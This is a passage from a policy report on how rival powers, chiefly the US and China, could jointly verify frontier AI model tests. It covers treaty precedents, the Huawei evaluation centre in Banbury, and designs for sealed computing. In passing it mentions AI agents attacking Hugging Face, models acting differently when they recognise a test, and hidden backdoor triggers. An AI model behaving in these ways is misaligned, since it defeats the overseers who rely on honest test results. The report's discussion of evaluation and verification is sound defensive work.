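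The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty without inspectors can fail. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention, which has no formal process for inspections, with four other security agreements. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly developed biological weapons, and defectors eventually exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal to verify the convention, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. American AI companies have similar secrets and would probably raise the same objection.

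### Votes, staff and money

Existing agreements offer several ways to divide power, and none fits two dominant countries well.

| Governing body | Who decides | Difficulty in an American-Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states: 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected | Either power could lose a vote and reject the result |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 states elected by the members | The two powers would cast only two of the 41 votes on their own models |
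| Commissions under the START nuclear treaties | The United States and Russia, by consensus | The sending side could block a bad result |

The IAEA's board shows how politics can enter a technical judgement. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against and 11 members abstaining. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the agency cannot impose penalties itself and can only report a state to the UN Security Council. In an AI agreement, reporting the United States or China, the two states that matter most, would be almost useless because each can veto the Council's resolutions.

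Bodies that work by consensus have also failed because one side stopped taking part. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, officials from the two countries settled disputes in a joint commission. Russia did not meet the Americans there after October 2021, halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI testing body that needed both powers' agreement before releasing any result could stop just as easily over a dispute about Taiwan or chip exports.

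The two governments could avoid a vote on individual results by agreeing beforehand on the test, the pass mark and the release date. The testing body's director would then publish the score even if one government objected, but the two governments would still have to choose the director. The IAEA's head needs the votes of two-thirds of its 35-member board, so any 12 board members can block a candidate. The General Conference, which includes all member states, must also approve the appointment. An AI body could require both powers to consent to the director's appointment but allow neither to dismiss the director during a fixed term.

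Staffing would probably be harder than voting. The body needs testers who know the newest models, and companies can pay them far more than the UN does. Borrowing staff from governments or laboratories would solve that quickly but would recreate UNSCOM's divided loyalties. Permanent staff would be more independent, but their knowledge would soon be out of date after they left a leading laboratory. As a compromise, borrowed experts could write the tests while permanent staff handled the machine holding the model.

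If the body charged its members on the UN's current scale, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. Losing either contribution would cut the budget by about a fifth, perhaps in the middle of a test. Members could pay several years in advance, so that a government angry about a result could not immediately withhold its money. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them use nuclear technology and chemistry peacefully. Countries without frontier models would probably want similar help with AI before they paid for tests of other countries' models.

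### WAICO's members and mandate

WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation whose invitation Singapore said it would consider, concentrates on that kind of help. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The founders include ten African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Serbia and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that five more countries, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed at a ceremony on July 31. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

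In November China became the first founding member, of 38 by then, to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. The United States is not a member, and WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, although Guterres attended the signing. He also spoke at the Shanghai conference where President Xi announced the organisation, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

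No published summary of WAICO's mandate mentions testing models. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes broad aims, such as promoting international cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The most specific list of WAICO's main functions is in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. The list includes harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The agreement could still cover testing, since a summary can leave out a clause, but it would be surprising if every summary left out a power to examine companies' closed models.

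China's plans for the organisation also point away from inspections. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing wants to add many more members, mostly from the Global South. Xi promised to help these countries build their own AI capacity. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes WAICO as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. It adds that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

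WAICO could acquire testing powers later. The IAEA was founded in 1957 largely to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and its inspections expanded greatly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Even if WAICO gained such powers, an American developer would have little reason to send it a closed model, because it is based in Shanghai and the United States is not a member. WAICO's work on technical standards could be more useful. Chinese and American testers would have less to argue about if WAICO's members adopted common definitions for describing tests and American standards bodies helped write them.

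### The UN's two AI bodies

The UN has broader membership but no more power to demand a model. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's terms of reference (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report synthesising existing research. The dialogue brings governments and others together to talk. Neither can test models, and both cover only non-military AI.

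The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, gives the panel's first evidence-based assessment of AI's capabilities, risks and effects. The panel can compare evaluations that others have published and point out where they disagree, but it cannot check a secret result for itself or require a company to provide an unreleased model.

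The panel could still help settle disputes about methods. If American and Chinese testers disagreed over whether a practice cyberattack was realistic, the panel's experts could assess the question without seeing either country's model weights. American opposition makes even this modest role uncertain. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, 117 countries supported them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

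## Independent evaluators and jointly vetted test centres

The UN's AI bodies cannot test models, but a few private groups already test closed models with the developers' permission. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research checks whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Two rival powers could hire such a group, or set up a centre whose staff and building they had both vetted. Britain and the Chinese company Huawei opened a similar centre in 2010.

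### How outsiders test closed models today

Evaluators get access to a model by signing a contract with its developer, and the contract usually requires confidentiality. The developer decides which version the evaluators see, for how long, and what they may publish. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. A rival government would have little use for a report that the developer could have blocked.

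*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. It draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. With grey-box access, evaluators might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or retrain the model on their own data. In the report, white-box access includes the training data and the company's design documents as well as the weights. The report uses the term "capability reconstruction" for the risk that a spy could rebuild a model from such documents.

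Giving outside evaluators access to a model creates ordinary security risks, such as stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the test is over. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Developers have become more cautious since, but they have no common standard to follow. The EU's code of practice commits companies to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" without defining how much access is sufficient.

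Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. With deeper access, evaluators can also look for a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. They describe a useful compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any experiment on the weights but cannot copy them. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, for example in a guarded room, but consider this infeasible for now. For remote tests they recommend protected hardware and confidentiality agreements, and they want national authorities to accredit the evaluators.

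Developers also use outsiders for purposes that would not help a rival much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three: confirming the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation can show that a company followed its own procedure, but a government that distrusts the procedure would want to use its own methods.

### What changes when the client is a foreign rival

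A developer can sue an evaluator that breaks a contract but cannot realistically sue a foreign intelligence service, so it would depend much more on vetting the evaluator's staff. National governments do this vetting, and a security clearance records one government's judgement that a person is loyal to it. The United States grants clearances only to its citizens, with rare exceptions, and holding one would make a tester less acceptable in Beijing.

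Both governments could vet everyone, but vetting files record debts, affairs and foreign relatives, which is the information spy recruiters look for. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. A tester who agreed to joint vetting would be giving a foreign government such a file voluntarily. The two powers could instead exchange only names and employment histories, as the nuclear inspectorate does, and accept that they would catch fewer spies.

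Export controls can apply even if nothing crosses a border. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A Chinese tester in San Francisco might therefore need a licence to read a technical document, and a team of five nationalities might need several. The government can also withdraw licences at short notice. The order that barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have removed most of an international team in an evening.

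Testers' own governments still have power over them after they pass vetting. China's intelligence law covers individual citizens as well as organisations. An American who once held a security clearance has a lifelong duty to protect the secrets it gave access to, and could be prosecuted for using them to write better test questions. Most testers will also want to go home and find another job in an industry their government can influence.

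### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier to British phone networks after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. The British government worried that Huawei's equipment might help China spy on those networks or shut them down. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, while GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearances. Staff needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

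In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei's employees could be independent of Huawei, and recommended that GCHQ employ them. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected this because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access to its code for anybody outside the company. AI developers have suppliers too, so an AI test centre could face the same difficulty.

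The government set up an oversight board in 2014 instead. A GCHQ executive chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and most of the other members came from government. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. New staff worked under escort until they received security clearance, which typically took six months. In 2017 three of them were not cleared and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). When the centre moved to a larger building in 2018, British officials inspected it for security, and Huawei's own specialists approved it to hold all the company's source code.

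The board's verdicts grew more critical as the centre examined more equipment. The board still considered the risks under control in its 2016 and 2017 reports. That changed in 2018, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher still. Huawei made some progress in the periods covered by the *Annual Report 2020* (2020) and the *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

| Board's report | Evaluations completed in the previous year | Main conclusion |
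|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | 5 of single products and 4 of whole networks in 2014 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | 27 products, 3 networks | Only "limited assurance", because of faults in how Huawei built its software |
| 2019 | 39 products, 3 networks | "Serious and systematic defects", several hundred flaws, and no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 products, 4 networks | Still limited assurance, with more flaws than the year before, some of them critical |
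| 2021 | 24 products, 5 networks | Huawei had fixed the reported flaws, but overall quality had not improved |

These reports are unusually good evidence because the board agreed on each one unanimously, so the Huawei executives on it endorsed severe criticism of their own company. The board also published its full analysis, with no confidential annex.

### Matching the code to the product

The centre's hardest problem was showing that it was examining the right software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler turns into the binary that the equipment runs. The centre examined source code in Banbury, but the phone companies installed binaries made in China. To show that the two matched, its staff had to build each product from the source code themselves and check that their binary was equivalent to Huawei's.

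At first, Huawei's headquarters sent only part of the code. When it sent the code again in 2017, every package contained more than the one it replaced. The centre's staff then found that Huawei's process did not reliably produce the same binary twice. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools were obsolete. By the 2018 report, one product had a repeatable build, but no British phone company could install that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned in 2019 that nobody could be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had examined.

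By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, each as a special project. This had taken nine years, with about 40 staff and a mostly cooperative supplier. The work was harder because four phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station. AI developers also update their models often, so a test centre would need technical proof of a model's identity and a rule about which updates require a new test.

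The centre also had to decide who should hear about a flaw first. It normally told the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but if a flaw was of national significance it could delay giving Huawei the full details, as it did in 2019. Britain had good reason to protect its networks first, but this meant that a signals-intelligence agency knew of a weakness in widely exported equipment before the manufacturer knew how to fix it. A testing agreement should set a deadline for telling a developer about a new way around its model's safeguards, because the side doing the testing might prefer to keep it to itself.

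### What became of Huawei in Britain

American export controls disrupted the centre more than any dispute between Britain and Huawei. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to those listed, and later added the British subsidiary that owned the centre. These restrictions delayed deliveries of testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the British government moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only way to keep the centre running.

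By then, the United States had tightened its rules again, and Huawei was replacing American parts. British officials concluded that they could no longer give sufficient assurance about some of its products. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reports that in July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered the removal of existing equipment by 2027. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced legally binding orders to 35 network operators. BT missed the end-of-2023 deadline to remove the equipment from its core network, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024).

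The government then stopped publishing the board's reports. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says none had appeared since 2021, although the centre was still working.

The Huawei centre is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. Huawei paid for the centre and opened its code to staff with British security clearance because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and Britain could buy elsewhere if the results were bad. A Chinese government that wants to check an American model has no purchase to withhold, so it would have to offer access to a Chinese model in return.

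### Whose report a suspicious government believes

Readers of the board's 2019 report drew very different conclusions from it. The board had found serious defects but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Caixin Global's headline, *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019), emphasised the second point. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed the report had confirmed that its equipment contained no back doors, which the board had not said. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) presented the findings as support for American concerns. Those concerns were partly about what Chinese law could make Huawei do in future, which examining existing code could not settle.

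Americans also disagree about their own evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on the dangers of AI. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has attracted particular criticism. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

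METR replies that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Its defenders add that the field is small and that people who have built frontier models are good at testing them. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen could replace these groups but would do little to reassure China.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) why neutrality may not make a mediator believable when telling one side in a dispute how determined its opponent is. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war would be tempted to warn that even a weak opponent will fight, since persuading the listener to give way always makes war less likely. The listener should therefore ignore the warning. The same warning from a friend is credible, because a friend would not want the listener to give up anything needlessly.

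The logic fits into a simplified formula. Let *g* be what the listener gains by standing firm, and *b* how much the mediator cares about that gain. Let *c* be the cost of a war to the mediator. If the listener stands firm, a weak opponent fights with a small probability *q* and a determined one with a larger probability *Q*. The mediator will tell the truth about both kinds of opponent only if

*qc* < *bg* < *Qc*

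A mediator who cares only about peace has *b* = 0 and fails the first condition. One who cares too much about the listener's gain fails the second, and would urge the listener to stand firm even against a determined opponent.

An AI test centre could have the same problem. If its director mainly wants to keep the peace between Washington and Beijing, a finding that an American model is safe would suit the director whether or not it is true. Beijing would have more reason to believe a team that China would blame for missing a danger. But Washington would not believe that team if it reported that the model was dangerous, and a single evaluator cannot favour both governments.

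This argument has two limits. Kydd's mediator can only make statements, while a tester can produce records for others to check. Kydd also found in a later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), that a lack of bias helps when the parties doubt each other's good intentions. A neutral chair might therefore be the best person to negotiate the testing rules, even if neither government would accept the chair's word on the result.

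### Two teams running the same test

If each government trusts only its own people, both can send a team. To test an American model, for example, teams trusted by Beijing and Washington would run the same tasks, with the same tools and time limits, and record their scores before seeing each other's. If the scores agree, each government hears the result from people it trusts. If they differ, the teams can compare records and look for the attempt where the results diverged.

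A safety report reassures a rival power more if that power trusts the evaluator. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and a 50% chance that the evaluator is honest. Beijing also assumes that an honest evaluator is always right and a dishonest one always reports that the model is safe. A "safe" report would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to about 18%. If Beijing were 95% sure that the evaluator was honest, the same report would lower that estimate to about 2%.

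A second team also adds a second route for leaks. In the earlier example, an intermediary had a 6% chance of compromise and its results had a 1% chance of leaking, for a total risk of 6.9%. Two separate teams, each with its own copy of the model, would raise the total to 12.5%, above the 10% risk of a direct test. Sharing one machine would reduce the risk to 8.7% if the building and machine account for 4% and each team for 2%.

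Even that figure is probably too low, because one of the teams now works for the rival. Its members would at least work in view of the other team, which has a strong reason to watch them closely. The two governments could also limit both teams to de facto white-box access.

If the teams run identical tasks, they will learn each other's questions and techniques. They could share a common set of tasks and keep a smaller set private, but then nobody could check the private results. Two teams also need twice as many qualified testers, who are already scarce.

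Honest teams will sometimes get different results by chance. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and each team makes 100 attempts, their success rates will differ by more than 14 percentage points in about one comparison in 20. The two governments would have to agree on an acceptable gap beforehand, or either could use a random difference as an excuse to reject a result it disliked.

### The Chinese case for replicable tests

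Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that rivals should build tests that reduce the need for trust instead of waiting for it. Dong, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University, writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. American institutions write most of the standards, and Dong thinks access to the strongest models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong also accepts Washington's complaint that safety promises mean little without outside verification.

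Under the proposed remedy, third parties would run tests that others can repeat, and systems would keep records that reveal tampering. Chinese, American and other scientists would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. Repeatable tests would solve part of Kydd's problem, because a government that can repeat a test does not have to believe whoever ran it first.

Repeating a test is easy with open weights, which would suit the many Chinese companies that publish theirs. With a closed model, someone has to give the second team access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, and that sharing these can reveal company secrets. Models also give different answers to the same question, so a repeated test will not produce exactly the same score.

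Dong acknowledges that political disagreements will remain. Governments will still argue about where the test data came from and where to set the limits. For example, two teams could agree that a model completes 30% of practice attacks while their governments disagree about whether that is too many. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

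## Sealed computing systems as the intermediary

Test centres give people access to secrets they could remember or be bribed to reveal. A sealed computing system could hold the model and the test questions together, run the test without anyone watching, and release only the results both sides have agreed to release. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar idea for about three decades. Their devices had to process far less data than an AI test would, but building one that both sides trusted was still hard.

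### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

An inspector can check whether a container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation from it. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, but a complete measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a yes or no, usually as a green or red light.

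The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The two countries considered letting the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. But its inspectors came from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build a bomb. The device would therefore check only a few properties, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Engineers built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

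In 2007 Britain, a nuclear power, began similar research with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. In one exercise of this UK-Norway Initiative, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, using simple electronics that both could understand.

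The two sides needed to design the information barrier jointly because they had opposite fears. The warhead's owner must be sure that the box has no hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container. Each will distrust a box that the other supplies, and even a jointly built one becomes suspect once either side has been alone with it.

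One remedy is to build several identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes the others home to dismantle. The inspector can't dismantle the box that measured the warhead, because it may have stored something secret. If the owner has rigged one box out of ten, there is a 10% chance that it is used for the measurement and a 90% chance that the inspector takes it home and finds the alteration. This works only if dismantling a box reveals any tampering.

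Building an electronic system that both sides trust is realistic if the electronics are very simple. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Nvidia's B300, which a frontier model might run on, has 208 billion. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) concludes that arms-control researchers never managed to build a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a minimal chip. An AI test therefore can't simply copy the nuclear solution.

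### A confidential test, step by step

Chip companies have developed a different kind of sealed system for commercial customers, called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read the data inside. Using one to process secret data is called confidential computing. Intel and AMD build these environments into their server processors, and Nvidia has included a version in its AI chips since the Hopper generation.

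Attestation lets outsiders check what code is running inside a sealed system. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with that of the code they approved and check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | Whom the two sides still have to trust |
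|---|---|---|
| Approve the code | Both sides read the test program and record its fingerprint | Their own reviewers, who could miss a hidden flaw |
| Attest | The chip signs a statement with the fingerprint of the program it has loaded | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and anyone else who can get at the signing keys |
| Load | The encrypted weights and test questions enter, and each side sends its decryption key to the protected environment | The same companies, and each side's own staff, who handle the keys |
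| Run | The chip decrypts the data internally and runs the test | The same companies, and the guards who keep attackers away from the machine |
| Release | The program issues the agreed result with a signature | The reviewers again, and whoever could cut the power or the cable before the result gets out |
| Destroy the keys | The program erases the keys, so that any encrypted files left behind are unreadable | The chip companies, since nobody outside can see whether the chip kept a copy |

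Using a sealed computing system as the intermediary would achieve the double-blind testing that the Singapore Consensus set as a goal. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks regulators and companies could use this approach widely today.

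A sealed computing system suits a planned test better than the general monitoring of a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of such mechanisms, cites an assessment by Lennart Heim and colleagues that detailed checks of what a customer is running are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. In a planned test, by contrast, both sides have already approved the code. A frontier model needs many chips at once, and these have to encrypt the data they exchange. Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips can do this at close to normal speed.

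### Whose chip is it?

The chip companies appear in most rows of the table, and they are a problem for a test between these two powers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that attestation is only as strong as trust in the hardware vendor. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that none of them had built in a back door or shared a signing key with Washington. Somebody with the right key could make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. An American developer would face the same problem with Huawei's chips.

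Beijing and Washington already suspect that rival governments could use technology companies against them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The American decision against Kaspersky rested on what the Russian government could make the company do.

Neither side could settle the matter by inspecting the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can examine all the transistors and wiring in an advanced chip without destroying it, and that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Dismantling dozens of chips would therefore reveal little about the one that holds the model. Random sampling could catch someone who had to alter many chips, but stealing the model may require altering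 only one.

These environments are also vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 American researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The keys let them forge attestations, including for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not intend the technology to stop physical attacks of this kind. Harack and colleagues report that Nvidia likewise did not intend the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They add that detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal data even when the protection is working.

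A commercial customer can accept this because few criminals get inside a cloud company's data centre, but in a test between rival powers, the host, the operator's staff and visiting inspectors all come near the machine. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but would not bet on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. The developer of an unreleased frontier model has to expect one.

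### Clusters that both sides guard

One response is to house the chips in a building that both sides control. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for catching companies that secretly train large models. AI chips would occasionally store a record of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of its training. Sampling works because a large training run uses thousands of chips. Checking the developer's account means rerunning parts of the training with its secret data, so this would be done on a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted, which could be in a neutral country. The scheme would show how a company had trained a model, but testers would still have to find out what the model could do.

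Harack and colleagues, whose lead authors are mostly at Oxford, extend the cluster idea to a "neutral mutually verified data center". Both sides would build, guard and monitor it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if anyone attacked the building.

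In the full scheme, the developer keeps running its models at home, where agreed hardware produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but it makes any later substitution detectable. When the checking side wants to examine something, the developer sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Machines there confirm that the data matches the commitment, run the checking side's secret tests on it, release the result and delete the data.

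The joint building limits the harm that the chips inside it can do, though it does not make them trustworthy. If an American chip contained a back door and the room had no network connection, the chip could not easily send out a Chinese model's weights, but it could still falsify the score. Isolation therefore protects secrets better than it protects the accuracy of the result. It also makes the site harder to monitor, because cameras and alarms have to send signals out of the room, and a spy might hide data in those signals.

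Some results need human judgement. A program can record whether a model broke into a practice network, but a biologist may have to judge whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor inside the centre could see selected material and send out one yes-or-no answer per question. Assessors would remember what they saw, so the two sides might ban them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. Harack and colleagues also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

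They believe construction could begin immediately. But they warn that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand serious attacks by a leading cyber power. Unlike an ordinary data centre, which has to keep out one set of intruders, this one would have to admit engineers from both rivals.

### Each side trusts only its own chips

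Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thinks researchers should largely give up on building advanced chips that two rival states both trust. In an alternative design, each side trusts only chips from its own suppliers, and both inspect the much simpler parts that connect the chips.

The most important of these parts is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it consists of two optical fibres whose glass cores are fused so that the light in one also enters the other. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it for alterations with a microscope. Other parts let light travel in only one direction, so a cable that brings questions into a room cannot carry answers out.

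The test room would hold at least three small clusters, each with different hardware and software. The developer's side would trust one, the checking side another and a third party the last. Adapted to a model evaluation, the design would work like this:

1. Splitters copy everything that enters the room, including the weights and the questions, to all three clusters.
2. Each cluster runs the same test separately.
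3. Each cluster compares its result with the others', and nothing leaves unless they agree.
4. The developer's own equipment receives the result and sends it out again as a fresh signal, which removes anything hidden in the timing or colour of the light.
5. Another splitter lets the checking side confirm that the developer's equipment passed the result on unchanged.

A Chinese developer's weights would then be on an American computer for the length of the test. The developer would accept this only if it was sure that the computer could not send a message out of the room, and Cankaya sets a very strict standard. A leak of fewer than ten bits from the test room could matter, whereas the aim for a whole data centre is to keep hidden signals below thousands of bits per second, which is too slow to be of much use to a cheat. The working paper leaves open how to install the machines, and even how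 to supply them with electricity, without creating a hidden channel.

The clusters must also produce exactly the same answers. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the same model can produce slightly different text on two machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 preprint, shows that a checker can reproduce a model's calculations to the last bit without changing the developer's software. The checker needs a record of the hardware, software and weights, and of how many requests the machine was processing together at each moment. A hacking test would be harder to reproduce than a list of questions, because the practice network would also have to respond identically all three times.

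Because all the clusters must agree, either side could block a result. The developer could program its cluster to disagree whenever the score was bad. The checking side could use deliberate faults to extract information, by programming its cluster to fail only if the weights had a particular property, so that each failure would reveal one bit. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation when either side exceeds it. The third cluster would at least show which machine disagreed with the other two.

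Cankaya designed this room as part of a larger system for monitoring everything a data centre does. Devices on the building's network cables would record fingerprints of all the traffic, and the checking side could later demand that the room re-examine a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for these devices. It does not cover guarding the data centre and the test room, so the people who guard them remain essential.

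### Cost and readiness

None of these designs has protected a frontier model from a rival state. They differ in how much of the equipment exists and where an attacker would probably start.

| Design | Main parts | Cost | Readiness in 2026 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Existing server and AI chips, and a program both sides have read | Low, since the feature comes with the chips | In commercial use | The chip's maker, and anyone who can touch the machine |
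| Shavit's cluster | Chips that keep records, inspectors, and a small cluster both sides trust | Small cluster, but inspectors must visit many sites | A proposal | Agreeing on chips for the cluster |
| Mutually verified data centre | A jointly guarded building, inspected machines and network equipment | No published estimate | A few years of serious work, according to Harack and colleagues | Physical security against two great powers |
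| Own-chip design | Three separate clusters, optical splitters and one-way links | Cankaya's target for the full monitoring system is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Parts on sale, early pilots under way | Hidden signals leaving the room, and faults that block a result |

The percentages in the last row are targets. The only other figure comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A test room could be as small as three server racks, so the equipment for a single test might cost less than hiring the guards.

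Engineers have begun to build some of the parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which monitors the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the results. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. Publishing failures is valuable because a government can't judge a sealed system from its designers' assurances.

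Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar view of how much work remains. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on equipment and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They expect that a determined state could get around the equipment until substantial progress is made on the open problems. They list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work.

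### What cryptographic proofs could replace

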